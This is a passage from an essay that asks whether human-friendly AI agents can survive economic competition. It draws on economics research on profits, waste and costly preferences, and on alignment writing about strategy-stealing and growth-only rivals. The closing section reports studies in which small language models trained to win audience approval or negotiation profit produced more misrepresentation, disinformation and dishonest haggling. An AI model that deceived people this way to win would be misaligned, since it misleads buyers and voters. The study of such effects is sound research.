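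This offers human-friendly agents some hope, but perhaps not for long. While AIs vary a lot in how well they predict, those differences could hide the cost of generosity. Once many of them predict equally well, patience determines which of them gain ground.

Under the theorem, what an investor likes to consume also doesn't affect survival, so wanting to help humans is no more dangerous than wanting yachts. An investor who wants to help humans isn't at a disadvantage if they are as patient as everyone else, but one who spends sooner than others is.

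Several of the theorem's conditions might fail in an AI economy. The theorem assumes that the total available for consumption has an upper limit, so an investor whose share dwindles to nothing also ends up with nothing in absolute terms. Blume and Easley say that their conclusions still hold if the total grows slowly enough but may fail if it grows too fast. If markets are incomplete, tastes can affect survival and the selection result can fail. The theorem also covers only investors who want to consume, so it would not apply to a rival that values growth for its own sake.

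Even where selection works, it can take a very long time. In *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008), Hongjun Yan studied investors who were wrong about how fast the economy would grow. If all investors had the same preferences, the mistaken ones couldn't survive in the long run, but with realistic numbers in the model, selection was "excessively slow". If preferences differed even slightly, an investor with persistently wrong beliefs could come to dominate the market.

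The cost of giving to humans may have little effect for many years, even if it looks decisive in a theorem. But a small difference in willingness to save can outweigh a large difference in judgment. Yan's result is also about mistaken beliefs, not generosity. An AI economy that doubled every few years would go through the same number of doublings much sooner than the financial markets Yan had in mind, so the slowness of selection today offers only limited reassurance.

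### Competing first and giving later

If spending early makes an agent lose ground, it can postpone the spending. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers a general form of this reply in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). An agent with good values can copy whatever strategy a ruthless agent uses to gain resources and influence, then use the proceeds for something better. The two agents behave identically until then, so neither has an advantage. In the growth race, this means setting *c* to zero for now.

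Humans need food before the competition ends, but keeping them alive until then may be cheap. An agent that starts with 100, earns a 30 percent return and spends a fixed 1 a year on their upkeep has about 783,000 after thirty years, while a rival that spends nothing on them has about 810,000. The first agent can then be as generous as it likes, with almost as much money as its rival.

Christiano calls this an assumption because it can fail. He accepts that AIs may gain influence over the long-term future if they care more about it than people do, but he considers this a one-time advantage that doesn't change the basic dynamics. A reader objected that even a one-time advantage could mean losing much of the universe's potential value. Christiano replied that he was indeed worried about people not understanding or caring about the long-term future. Another objection was that an AI that defers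 to its user's preferences may also defer to the user's mistakes, and would then lose to an AI that no one holds back. Christiano answered that the AI should follow what the user would want on reflection, including to acquire influence and remain in control of it. Several readers found it hard to see how an AI could do that and stay under the user's control.

If the competition never ends, an agent that waits thirty years to spend on humans starts falling behind then instead of now. Waiting solves the problem only if its rivals eventually stop benefiting from further growth or can no longer take what it has.

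Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term future, argued in 2012 that space colonization has such an end point. He imagined two neighbouring civilizations that begin to expand at the same time. The "Eudaimonians" want to fill star systems with people living rich, happy lives, and the "Locusts" only want to expand as fast as possible. Both send out probes that build more probes wherever they arrive. A probe already has to carry a lot of information for navigation and manufacturing, so an instruction to create good lives later might increase the data by one part in a billion. Since the data are only a small part of the probe, Shulman suggested that the instruction might slow it by one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind the Locusts. Meteorite impacts and uneven distances between stars would make a bigger difference.

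If space were unlimited, even this tiny handicap would eventually be fatal, just as exp(−*crt*) approaches zero over time for any positive *c*. But the universe is expanding, and galaxies beyond a few billion light-years are already out of reach, so selection can act only over a limited distance. Shulman added that computers can compare copies of their instructions and correct errors, so the probes' goals would mutate far less than genes do.

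Robin Hanson, an economist who had written about wasteful races to colonize space, agreed that the strategy could work but thought it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that it's easier to program self-control into a probe than to find a human who has it. Another reader doubted that anyone would pay to build such probes, and asked whether the Eudaimonians could defend a star system once they began using it for something other than weapons. Shulman thought that the distances between stars would help the defenders, and that if attacked, they could at least quickly use up their resources on worthwhile lives, although this would rule out plans that need trillions of years.

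Shulman's argument is about whether good values can survive, and it applies only indirectly to people alive now. His probes carry an instruction but no people. The people back home still need land, energy and protection while the probes travel. But a civilization spread across many galaxies would use only a tiny part of its resources on one inhabited planet, so this resembles the case of fixed upkeep under steady growth.

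### Rivals that want only growth

In a 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith used locust-like values, which are only about growing and consuming as fast as possible, to show where strategy stealing might break down. He contrasted them with the values of an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible. That AI gathers resources in order to use them, so wasting them in a race is a loss. It and a human-friendly agent would both be better off if they agreed to slow down. An agent with locust-like values might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent faster, and it gains nothing from such an agreement.

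A human-friendly agent could copy this strategy, but it would destroy the resources it was competing for. Shulman's partial answer was that the Eudaimonians would also burn resources at the beginning, when each gain in speed brings them many more galaxies, and would stop when few unclaimed galaxies remained. The Locusts' only advantage would come from the resources the Eudaimonians refused to burn.

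How much a speed advantage matters depends on its size. Suppose the two civilizations start 10 light-years apart and can each reach galaxies up to 10 billion light-years away. If the Locusts are faster by less than one part in a billion, they gain less than 10 light-years over the whole distance, so the Eudaimonians still arrive first at many of the galaxies on their own side. If the Locusts are 1 percent faster, they make up the 10 light-years within the first thousand light-years and arrive first almost everywhere beyond that. Shulman's one part in a trillion is far below the threshold and Carlsmith's 1 percent is far above it, but neither figure was measured.

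Locusts could also force others to spend resources on defense. If defending a galaxy takes far fewer resources than attacking it, a peaceful civilization can keep most of what it has for other purposes. Carlsmith was struck by how confidently some people told him this would be true of wars in space. If they're wrong, everyone near the locusts has to build weapons, and no treaty could end the arms race because locusts like building weapons.

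Carlsmith mentioned other ways in which good values could put an agent at a disadvantage. It may refuse to lie or steal when its rivals do both. It may also spend resources to keep its values from drifting, which an agent that doesn't care about its successors' values need not do. And if it has to protect frail biological humans, it has a vulnerability that its enemies lack. This last disadvantage is the closest to human upkeep. An enemy can increase it at will by threatening the humans, which the calculation with a fixed *k* doesn't account for.

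Carlsmith didn't conclude that goodness must lose. He was optimistic that agents with ordinary goals could coordinate to avoid many wasteful races, and he said that competitiveness has no single ranking, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. But he thought the strategy-stealing assumption may well be false for locust-like values. If so, the best futures would require someone to stop agents with such values from arising or gaining power. He found this frightening too, because an authority strong enough to do it could also become tyrannical or stop all further growth and discovery.

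## How close real economies come to zero profit and zero waste

Companies in market economies have competed long enough for us to check how close competition has brought them to zero profit and zero waste. Economists measure the two separately, using profit figures to judge whether owners earn more than the normal return and productivity figures to judge whether some firms use more resources than others to make the same product. A low profit does not prove that a firm is efficient, as the translation agents with unneeded employees showed.

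### How long high profits last

One year of high profits doesn't contradict the textbook model, because newcomers need time to enter. A better test is whether the same companies still earn more than others many years later. Suppose a company's profit rate is *x* points above the average. Economists often assume that next year's gap will be *a* + λ*x*, where λ is the fraction of this year's gap that carries over, and they estimate *a* and λ from the company's history. If λ is between 0 and 1, the gap settles at *a*/(1 − λ).

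With *a* = 1 and λ = 0.5, for example, a company that starts 10 points above average is 6 points above it after a year, 4 after two years and 3 after three. Its advantage keeps shrinking toward 2 points, which competition never removes. If the average company earns the normal return, zero profit in the long run requires *a* to be zero for every company.

Dennis Mueller, in *Profits in the Long Run* (1986), studied the 1,000 largest US manufacturing firms of 1950 and 1972 and found lasting differences in profitability. The companies whose profits stayed high had large market shares and sold products that buyers didn't regard as interchangeable with a rival's. When such companies merged with others, their profits fell towards the average, and the mergers didn't generally raise profitability.

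Large firms that stay in business for decades may be unusually successful, so studying only them could exaggerate the persistence of profits. The economist Adelina Gschwandtner therefore compared US companies that survived the second half of the twentieth century with companies that disappeared. The profits of the companies that disappeared were closer to what would be expected under competition, but she found significant persistence in both groups. Estimates of persistence also depend on the statistical model, since an equation with a single λ can overstate persistence if profits adjust faster at some times than at others.

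Whole industries seem to come closer to the normal return than individual companies do. *Testing Profit Rate Equalization in the US Manufacturing Sector* separated long-run profit differences that depend on competitive conditions, such as concentration, from those that compensate for risk and similar factors. Industries with no statistically significant difference of the first type held 75 percent of manufacturing capital and earned 72 percent of manufacturing profits. Some of these industries may still have had differences that were too small or too noisy to detect. The results for industries and companies are consistent if capital moves fairly easily into a profitable industry but newcomers can't reproduce what its best companies have.

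### Profits across the US economy

Profits reported in the news are a poor guide to economic profit. Fortune (2026) reported that US corporate profits had risen from 8 percent of GDP in 1982 to 15.85 percent, as calculated by KPMG chief economist Diane Swonk. These are accounting profits, which, unlike economic profit, include the normal return on the owners' capital. Labour's share of national income also fell to a new low in 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026), but the money workers no longer receive could be going to machines, interest or rent.

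Barkai (2020), in *Declining Labor and Capital Shares*, tried to separate the normal return from economic profit, which he calls pure profit, at US corporations outside finance. He estimated the yearly cost of using each type of capital, accounting for the cost of borrowed and shareholders' money, wear, taxes and expected changes in the capital's price. He subtracted this cost, employees' pay and production taxes from value added, which is the value of the companies' output minus the cost of the materials and services they bought. On the fitted trend, the remainder rose from −5.6 percent of value added in 1984 to 7.9 percent in 2014.

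The negative figure for 1984 would mean owners as a group earned less than the normal return, although Barkai may have set that return too high. He assumed that shareholders always require 5 percentage points more than the yield on ten-year government bonds. If they require less, true profits were higher than he estimated in every year. Companies may also own capital the official statistics miss, such as brands and know-how, and counting it would lower the profit figure. Barkai found that missing capital could explain most of the rise only if it was worth much more in 2014 than all the capital the statistics include.

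Economic profit has not moved steadily towards zero either. *70 Years of US Corporate Profits* (Barkai and Benzell, 2018) extended the calculation back to 1946. The profit share fell until the early 1980s and then rose, but in 2015 it was still below its level just after the Second World War.

*The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, 2020) uses the accounts of publicly traded US firms from 1955 to 2016 to estimate markups, or how far prices exceed marginal cost. It estimates that the average markup was 21 percent in 1980 and 61 percent in 2016. The median firm's markup hardly changed. The average rose because the highest markups grew and firms with high markups gained market share. The average profit, after overheads and the cost of capital, rose from about 1 percent of sales to about 8 percent.

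Nobody observes marginal cost directly, so these economists inferred the markup from production. If a firm minimizes its costs, the ratio of its price to its marginal cost equals γ/*s*, where *s* is the share of revenue it spends on some input it can adjust freely, and γ is the percentage by which output rises when it uses 1 percent more of that input. If the input takes 50 percent of revenue and γ is estimated at 0.60, the ratio is 1.2, a markup of 20 percent. If γ is really 0.55, the true markup is 10 percent, so a small error in γ has doubled the estimate. Fernald, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Micro and Macro Perspectives on Production-Based Markups*, describe the markup as a residual because it includes any error the researcher makes about technology. They report that most studies of whole industries, which use growth rates, find markups of only 3 to 6 percent.

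Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026) made a more damaging criticism in a comment on *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*. They found that the code behind the 2020 results dropped 27 percent of the available observations, for reasons the article did not mention. Most of the dropped observations came from firms that don't report overheads separately, and these firms tend to have lower markups. With the observations restored, markups rose sharply only towards the end of the period, and almost entirely in finance and insurance. Even there the rise was partly an accounting effect, because the data include a bank's interest income in sales but usually leave out its interest payments. Without finance, the average markup rose from just under 30 percent in the mid-1980s to about 35 percent in 2016.

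De Loecker and his co-authors replied that a few small drug companies with hardly any sales had distorted the new estimates. Benkard and colleagues then removed the drug industry and got nearly the same result. Their case against a broad rise in markups looks strong, at least for this data set and method. But they still estimate that prices are well above marginal cost, and they too find that the highest markups have grown.

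A markup isn't necessarily profit, since a firm may need it to cover fixed costs such as research. If μ is the ratio of price to marginal cost and *R* is the ratio of average cost to marginal cost, then economic profit as a share of revenue is 1 − *R*/μ. A software company that charges 50 percent above marginal cost makes no economic profit if its average cost is also 50 percent above marginal cost.

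*The Micro-Aggregated Profit Share* (Hasenzagl and Pérez, 2023) found that fixed costs had offset the whole rise in markups among publicly traded US firms. The ratio of price to marginal cost rose from 1.10 in 1970 to 1.23 in 2020, while the ratio of average to marginal cost rose from 1.00 to 1.13. Together, these ratios imply a profit of about 9 percent of revenue in 1970 and 8 percent in 2020. The paper estimates profit at a constant 18 percent of GDP, which is higher than the share of revenue because firms also sell to one another, so total sales exceed GDP.

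Hasenzagl and Pérez estimate lower markups than De Loecker and his co-authors mainly because they average differently. Suppose two firms each have sales of 100, but one has variable costs of 100 and the other has 50. Their ratios of sales to cost are 1 and 2, which average 1.5 when weighted by sales. Together, the firms have sales of 200 and costs of 150, a ratio of 1.33. Hasenzagl and Pérez use an average that gives this lower figure.

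| Study | Firms and years | Markup | Economic profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Loecker and colleagues | Publicly traded, 1980 to 2016 | 21 to 61 percent | 1 to 8 percent of sales |
| Benkard and colleagues | Publicly traded without finance, mid-1980s to 2016 | just under 30 to 35 percent | not estimated |
| Hasenzagl and Pérez | Publicly traded, 1970 to 2020 | 10 to 23 percent | 18 percent of GDP throughout |
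| Barkai | Corporations outside finance, 1984 to 2014 | not estimated | −5.6 to 7.9 percent of value added |

Some of the newest research looks at workers rather than customers. Ren and Zhang (2025), in *Price Markups or Wage Markdowns?*, find in US Census data that price markups have been stable, while firms increasingly pay workers less than those workers add to revenue. An AI company without human employees could not profit from human workers in this way. Economists still disagree about the trend in market power. Jonathan Baker and Fiona Scott Morton defend the view that it has grown for decades, because studies with different weaknesses reach the same conclusion. Nathan Miller, in *Rising Market Power*, prefers studies of single industries, such as cement and wholesaling, which attribute long-run changes mainly to technology.

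The level of profit matters more to the zero-slack argument than its trend, and estimates of the level range from below zero to nearly a fifth of GDP. Economic profit across the economy may have been close to zero around 1980, but owners still had plenty of income. On Barkai's trend for 2014, the cost of capital was 25 percent of value added and pure profit was 7.9 percent. Much of the 25 percent went to replacing worn-out equipment. A rough calculation from his figures leaves about 12 percent of value added, before allowing for inflation, as the return to lenders and shareholders, which they would have received even under perfect competition.

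High profits can also coexist with free entry. If most new companies fail, the winners' profits may only make up for the losers' losses, so founders expect zero profit when they start. De Loecker and colleagues calculate that this would explain their figures only if unrecorded start-up costs had risen from 1 to 8 percent of later sales. Even if costs did rise that much, the winners would still have their profits, since nothing obliges them to repay other people's losses.

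### Airlines

In some industries, owners earn less than the normal return for years. In its December 2025 outlook, the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, put airlines' return on invested capital at a little under 7 percent for both 2025 and 2026. It put their cost of capital, the return investors could expect elsewhere at similar risk, at a little over 8 percent. Net profit was about 4 percent of revenue, or roughly $8 per passenger. IATA lobbies against taxes and airport charges, so it has a reason to emphasize low earnings, but airlines have a long record of poor returns. Their average return exceeded the cost of capital for a few years in the mid-2010s, but this was unusual.

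Airlines resemble the producers who cannot leave the market. Many passengers choose the cheapest seat, and once a flight is scheduled, an extra passenger costs very little, so airlines are tempted to sell the last seats at almost any price. Governments rescue national carriers, and US bankruptcy law lets an airline shed debts and keep flying, so capacity that would otherwise disappear stays in the market.

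Even airlines have some discretion, because one that earns almost 7 percent on its capital still has money left for its owners unless it is deep in debt. Returns also vary widely around the average, and a few low-cost carriers, such as Ryanair, have earned good returns for many years while selling much the same product as other airlines.

### Waste inside firms and between them

When a firm gets less out of its workers and machines than it could, economists call the shortfall X-inefficiency, after Harvey Leibenstein's *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"* (1966). Economists had estimated that monopoly prices cost the US economy less than a tenth of a percent of its output, because they counted only the harm from producing too little of some goods. Leibenstein thought that X-inefficiency caused a much larger loss. One of his examples was a pair of oil refineries in Egypt, less than half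 a mile apart. For many years, labour productivity at one was nearly double that at the other, until new managers took over the less productive refinery and began to improve it rapidly with the same workers.

George Stigler objected in *The Xistence of X-Efficiency* (1976) that people do not aim to maximize output. Workers who take life easier produce fewer goods and more leisure, and an economist who counts only the goods will treat the leisure as waste. In his view, differences in knowledge or managers' ability are differences in inputs, and better inputs cost money.

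Stigler's objection is a fair criticism of the word "waste", but it doesn't support the zero-slack argument. A refinery that survives for years while its staff work at an easy pace has slack, whether or not we call it waste, and the staff benefit from it.

Later research confirmed that such gaps are common. Chad Syverson's *What Determines Productivity?* (2011) summarizes his measurements of US manufacturing plants in 1977, which compared plants within several hundred narrowly defined industries. In the average industry, the plant at the 90th percentile of productivity produced 1.92 times as much as the plant at the 10th from the same measured quantities of labour, capital and materials.

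A gap this wide also gives efficient plants slack. If all plants sold the same product at a price that just covered the costs of the 10th-percentile plant, the 90th-percentile plant could cover its own costs with about 52 percent of its revenue. In practice the surplus is smaller, because plants differ in location and quality and many don't compete directly. But as long as customers need the output of inefficient plants, those plants' high costs keep the price up for everyone, and the owner of an efficient plant can spend some of the surplus without falling behind the inefficient ones.

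In *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India* (2009), Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow studied the output an economy loses when labour and capital are at the wrong firms. Even if every firm produces at the lowest possible cost, output is lost when a machine at one firm would add twice as much at another. In their model, revenue per unit of labour and capital combined should be equal across the firms in an industry, so larger differences mean worse misallocation. They estimated that if these differences were only as large as in the United States, manufacturing productivity would be 30 to 50 percent higher in China and 40 to 60 percent higher in India. Competition had not brought either country to zero waste. But misallocation isn't in itself slack, because nobody can spend output that the economy never produced.

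### What happens when competition increases

Ready-mixed concrete is useful for studying competition because it is nearly the same everywhere and hardens in the truck, which limits each plant to nearby customers. In *Market Structure and Productivity* (2004), Syverson compared local US markets for it. Where construction was dense, builders could switch suppliers more easily because more plants were within reach. Plants in these markets were more productive on average and differed less in productivity, mainly because fewer of them were very unproductive. Syverson's explanation was that inefficient plants cannot survive where customers have alternatives.

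Matthew Backus studied the same industry in *Why Is Productivity Correlated with Competition?* (2020) and offered a different explanation. Competition seemed to make the plants themselves more productive, perhaps because managers tried harder or because plants specialized. He found no evidence of selection, in which more competitive markets would drive out more of the inefficient plants or shift more sales to the efficient ones.

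The difference between the two explanations matters for owners who support humans. Under Syverson's explanation, competition removes a high-cost firm whatever its owner wants. Under Backus's, competition works largely by pressing managers to cut costs, and an owner who can afford a lower return might resist that pressure. The next section, on costly preferences, considers how long such an owner could last.

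When an industry faces new competition after a long period without any, it can shed much of its waste quickly. James Schmitz described such a case in *What Determines Productivity? Lessons from the Dramatic Recovery of the U.S. and Canadian Iron Ore Industries* (2005). For nearly a century, iron ore mines near the Great Lakes had faced no foreign competition for sales to local steel mills. In the early 1980s, Brazilian producers offered ore in Chicago at much lower prices. The local mines doubled their output per worker in a few years, after a decade of little change. Most of the gain came from new work practices, which ended overstaffing and kept equipment running for more of the day.

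This is the closest of these cases to the zero-slack argument. The overstaffed mines were paying people they didn't need, somewhat like an AI agent that keeps unneeded humans on its payroll. This lasted while the mines were sheltered from competition and collapsed soon after they lost that shelter. If the argument is right, upkeep that raises the cost of a product should follow the same pattern.

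### Why gaps in productivity remain

Good management is hard to copy. *Does Management Matter?* (2013), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, reports an experiment with large textile firms near Mumbai. Consultants gave a randomly chosen group of plants months of free help with routine practices such as recording defects, maintaining machines and tracking stock. Productivity in these plants rose by 17 percent in the first year. The firms could have adopted the practices earlier, but many owners had never heard of them or doubted that they would pay. When the researchers returned nine years later, the plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted.

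*What Drives Differences in Management Practices?* (2019), by Bloom and another group of colleagues, reports a survey of about 35,000 US manufacturing plants in which 40 percent of the variation in management practices was between plants of the same firm. Ignorance and distance between firms don't fully explain this variation, because those plants have the same owner, who has a strong incentive to spread the best practice. Differences in management accounted for more than a fifth of the variation in productivity.

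Local demand protects some inefficient plants, such as a town's only concrete supplier. Firms also take time to adjust their capital. A firm that could use another furnace may wait to see whether demand lasts, and a firm with too many furnaces cannot sell them without a loss. At any moment, both appear to have the wrong amount of capital, although each may be making the best of its situation. John Asker, Allan Collard-Wexler and Jan De Loecker argued in *Dynamic Inputs and Resource (Mis)Allocation* (2014) that adjustment costs explain much of the apparent misallocation of capital. Their evidence was that it is largest in industries where productivity fluctuates most.

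Part of the gap exists only in the data, so real economies are closer to zero waste than they appear in the raw figures. Researchers usually know a plant's sales but not its prices or the quality of its products, so a plant that charges more can look more productive. Plants also make mistakes in surveys. In *Misallocation or Mismeasurement?* (2021), Mark Bils, Peter Klenow and Cian Ruane corrected for measurement error, which reduced the estimated gains from moving resources between plants by 20 percent in India and 60 percent in the United States.

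### If copies of an AI ran the firms

No study has measured productivity gaps among firms run entirely by AIs, so what follows is inference from these causes. Suppose every firm in an industry could install an exact copy of the best manager.

The gaps due to management would probably shrink most. A consultant can only describe good practice to an owner, but a copied AI would bring the skill itself, including whatever its developers couldn't put into words. It would not lose half of its routines in nine years unless something in the firm changed them. A single firm's plants might still differ, because a routine that suits one plant's machines, suppliers and customers may not suit another's. If one firm owns the best AI and keeps it from rivals, the gap between that firm and the others could grow.

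Distance and adjustment costs would largely remain. However good the management, concrete can't last all day in a truck, and a furnace takes time to build. AI could forecast demand better and so make fewer mistakes about how many furnaces to build, but if technology changed faster, more equipment would be out of date at any moment.

Identical AI managers could also all waste the same resources. If every copy overlooked a cheaper process, economists would find no gap between firms, even though all of them were producing at more than the lowest possible cost. No firm would undercut the rest until someone introduced a different AI. Spending on human upkeep could persist in the same way, since equally generous copies would not displace one another, as in Mohseni's model, until some firm adopted a less generous AI.

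A firm can copy a rival's AI manager without acquiring the advantages behind lasting profits, such as a large market share, a trusted brand or a site on a cold river. Where firms have no such advantages, copying would bring their costs closer together, and competition could push prices down towards those costs much faster than it has in human industries. The surplus that efficient firms now earn because others are inefficient would disappear.

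This change could be worse for humans than the total amount of slack suggests. Some of today's slack reaches people without anyone choosing to give it to them, through an easy pace of work or a job that a stricter manager would have cut. AI managers and workers would remove that kind first. The remaining slack would go to whoever owned the capital, land and strongest market positions, and other people would receive part of it only if those owners chose to share it or the law required them to.

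## Whether preferences that cost money survive competition

In principle, an owner can keep unneeded people on her payroll for as long as she accepts a lower return. How long such owners last in practice is an empirical question. AI agents don't yet support humans at their own expense, so the closest evidence comes from employers who gave up profit to discriminate, people who could earn more by behaving badly, and language models trained to win customers.

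### Discrimination in banks, factories and start-ups

Becker expected competition to ruin many employers who pay extra to avoid certain workers, but Goldberg's employers, who enjoy having favoured workers around, could survive. Economists test such predictions by looking for a rise in competition unrelated to employers' attitudes, such as the one in US banking. Until the 1970s, only twelve states let banks open branches freely within the state, so many banks had few rivals. The other states lifted their restrictions at different times over the next 25 years.

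Black and Strahan (2001), in *The Division of Spoils*, found that deregulation lowered men's pay in banking by about 12 percent and women's by only 3 percent. A woman who had earned $70 for every $100 a man earned would afterwards have earned about $77 for every $100. They compared bank employees' pay with other people's pay in the same state, before and after deregulation, and subtracted the same comparison for states that had not deregulated. They used data on full-time workers from a US government household survey for 1977 to 1997. Black (1999), in *Investigating the link between competition and discrimination*, found that women's share of managers' jobs rose by about 4 percentage points, from an average of roughly 40 percent.

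The natural reading is that sheltered banks had money to spare and gave more of it to men. The men are therefore the closest counterpart to humans supported by an AI agent. They received more than the banks needed to pay them, and they lost much of the extra when rivals arrived. But they lost only about an eighth of their pay, and employment in banking did not fall significantly, because the banks still needed their work. The study offers no evidence about what would have happened to people whose whole income was a favour.

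Black also describes a study of foreign trade she did with Elizabeth Brainerd. It compared US manufacturing industries in which the four largest firms made at least 40 percent of sales with industries that were already competitive and so had little room to discriminate. Between 1977 and 1994, imports narrowed the pay gap between similar men and women more in the concentrated industries. The extra competition accounts for about a quarter of the narrowing in that period. But in other ways, perhaps by replacing low-skilled work, trade lowered women's relative pay by more than reduced discrimination raised it.

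Competition can reduce discrimination even if no employer's views change. *Bank deregulation and racial inequality in America* (Levine, Levkov and Rubinstein, 2013) found that bank deregulation raised Black workers' relative wages across the economy by making it easier for new firms to enter. An AI agent that always supported humans could lose ground to newcomers in the same way.

In *Competition and Gender Prejudice* (2014), Weber and Zulehner followed Austrian start-ups using records that link firms to their employees. They treated a low share of women, compared with the industry average, as a sign of prejudice. Firms that started with the lowest shares closed about 18 months earlier than firms with a median share. The low-share firms that survived hired more women over time. Weber and Zulehner found no difference in survival between firms with a median share and firms with the highest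 shares, so any mild prejudice in the median firms did not measurably shorten their lives. A very low share of women may also be a sign of generally poor management, in which case prejudice alone would shorten a firm's life by less than 18 months.

Established firms may be under less pressure. In *Market Forces and Sex Discrimination*, Judith Hellerstein, David Neumark and Kenneth Troske found that among US plants with market power, those that employed more women made higher profits, as Becker's theory predicts. But the paper found little evidence that plants with fewer women grew more slowly or were more likely to change owners within five years.

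Discrimination has also outlasted decades of competition. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious job applications to 108 of the largest US companies. Applicants with distinctively Black names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to hear back than applicants with distinctively white names. The worst fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half the difference. Turning away a few good applicants probably costs a large company very little, which may be one reason the practice has lasted.

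### Ethics as something owners pay for

In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, Shleifer (2004) applies Becker's reasoning to ethics in general. He assumes that a business owner values ethical conduct and that it is a normal good, meaning that people buy more of it when their income rises. If rivals cut their costs by acting unethically, the market price falls and so does the owner's income. She then spends less on ethical conduct, although her values haven't changed.

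The owner in the earlier example has capital of 100, sells 50 worth of goods a year, pays bills of 45 and keeps 5. Suppose her rivals begin to employ children, which reduces their bills to 42. The price falls until the same goods sell for 47, and the rivals again keep 5. If she refuses to employ children, she keeps only 2, so a refusal that cost her nothing when her rivals also refused now costs her three fifths of her income. If child labour saved the rivals 6 instead of 3, the goods would sell for 44 and she would lose 1 a year.

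Shleifer's other examples are corruption, executive pay, the manipulation of company earnings, and universities' commercial activities. Corruption spreads easily when an official takes a bribe to reduce a company's taxes, because both sides gain and neither has a reason to report the other. Companies that pay the full tax then have to compete with companies that don't.

Shleifer doubts that persuasion can do much where competition is intense. Protesters can put pressure on Nike because its brand brings in extra income, some of which it can spend on better conduct. A subcontractor without that income would go out of business if it spent the same way. Government regulation does more, but he expects it to fail often where enforcement is weak. He also expects little from customers, since most of them want cheaper shoes and don't care who makes them. Dewatripont and Tirole (2022) give other people's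 morals a larger role. In their framework, some customers buy less from an immoral supplier, and some investors accept a lower return from an ethical firm, so the owner doesn't always bear the whole cost.

Shleifer nevertheless thinks that competition probably promotes ethical behaviour in the long run, because it makes societies richer and richer people will pay more for ethical conduct, both as customers and through the governments they fund. He adds that moral views tend to become more inclusive as people grow richer. He does not estimate how the two effects compare. The decline in child labour fits his optimism, although schooling and law also contributed. The International Labour Organization and UNICEF estimate that the number of child labourers fell from 246 million in 2000 to 138 million in 2024.

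His optimism depends on who gets richer. Today, competition among shoe manufacturers raises the incomes of people who can vote for a ban on child labour. If AI agents received nearly all the income from growth, their willingness to pay would matter instead, and humans would benefit only if the agents treated human welfare as a normal good.

### An experiment with 45 designs

Competition might also weaken people's morals directly, even when nobody faces ruin. In one laboratory experiment, fewer people gave up money to save a mouse's life when they were competing in a market than when they decided alone. Later experiments with other designs gave conflicting results.

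Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, asked many research teams to design their own tests of whether competition affects moral behaviour. Each test had to compare a group whose members competed against a group whose members did not, using real money and no deception, but the teams could choose how to represent competition and moral behaviour. The organizers ran 45 of the designs online in January 2022 and randomly assigned 18,123 participants to them.

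On average, competition made behaviour slightly less moral, with an effect of −0.086 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval −0.144 to −0.027). If behaviour followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen competitor would have behaved less morally than a randomly chosen non-competitor about 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if competition had no effect.

The results varied a good deal between designs, with four showing a clear negative effect and one a clear positive effect. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect had a standard deviation of 0.169 across designs, about twice the size of the average effect. If the true effects followed a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in roughly three designs out of ten. Taken alone, the half of the designs that the teams rated highest gave no convincing evidence of a negative effect.

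The experiment is good evidence that competition doesn't quickly turn most people into ruthless profit-seekers. But no participant could go bankrupt or lose market share to a less scrupulous rival, so it doesn't test whether competition drives out more scrupulous competitors, as the zero-slack argument assumes. That could happen even if competition changes each person's behaviour only slightly.

### Language models trained to win

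Companies can change an AI system's behaviour much faster than competition changes a population of firms. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win an audience's approval. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news stories. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played twenty audience members with different personalities, who each chose between two messages.

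In the simpler of the two training methods, the model learned to imitate the messages that most of the audience had preferred. The second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict what audience members thought of each message. El and Zou then had the trained model compete with its earlier version, and used GPT-4o to look for false or harmful statements. The table gives their results for text feedback.

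| Task and model | Share of contests won after training | Type of falsehood | Messages containing it, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9 percent | Misrepresentation | 2.3 to 2.6 percent |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5 percent | Misrepresentation | 0.9 to 1.3 percent |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9 percent | Disinformation | 5.1 to 6.4 percent |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0 percent | Disinformation | 5.7 to 7.2 percent |
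| Social media, Llama | 52.4 percent | Disinformation | 7.8 to 5.5 percent |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5 percent | Disinformation | 1.7 to 4.8 percent |

Falsehoods became more common in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions to be truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. But the link between winning and lying is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate with hardly any gain in sales, while Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. The abstract reports a 6.3 percent increase in sales alongside a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. Most of the increases also start from a low level, so nearly all the sales pitches still had no detected misrepresentation.

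The main limitation is the simulated audience, whose members judged each message without being able to try the product, check the news story or remember who had lied to them. El and Zou tested one result on people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent. This confirms that the pitches had become more persuasive, but the participants couldn't return a product that didn't match its description. When El and Zou described the simulated audience by age, income and similar traits instead of by life story, populist campaign rhetoric and misleading sales pitches still increased. Election disinformation was unchanged on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

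Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) tested the same concern in *Used Car Salesbots?* by having language models haggle over everyday goods such as rice and soap. Five untrained models often misled the other side when only they knew both sides' limits, but this didn't help them, and they got less than half of the gains from trade. Training models on profit made them better negotiators and less honest. When the researchers trained buyers and sellers together, the sellers became aggressive and the two sides' combined gains fell below those of the untrained models.

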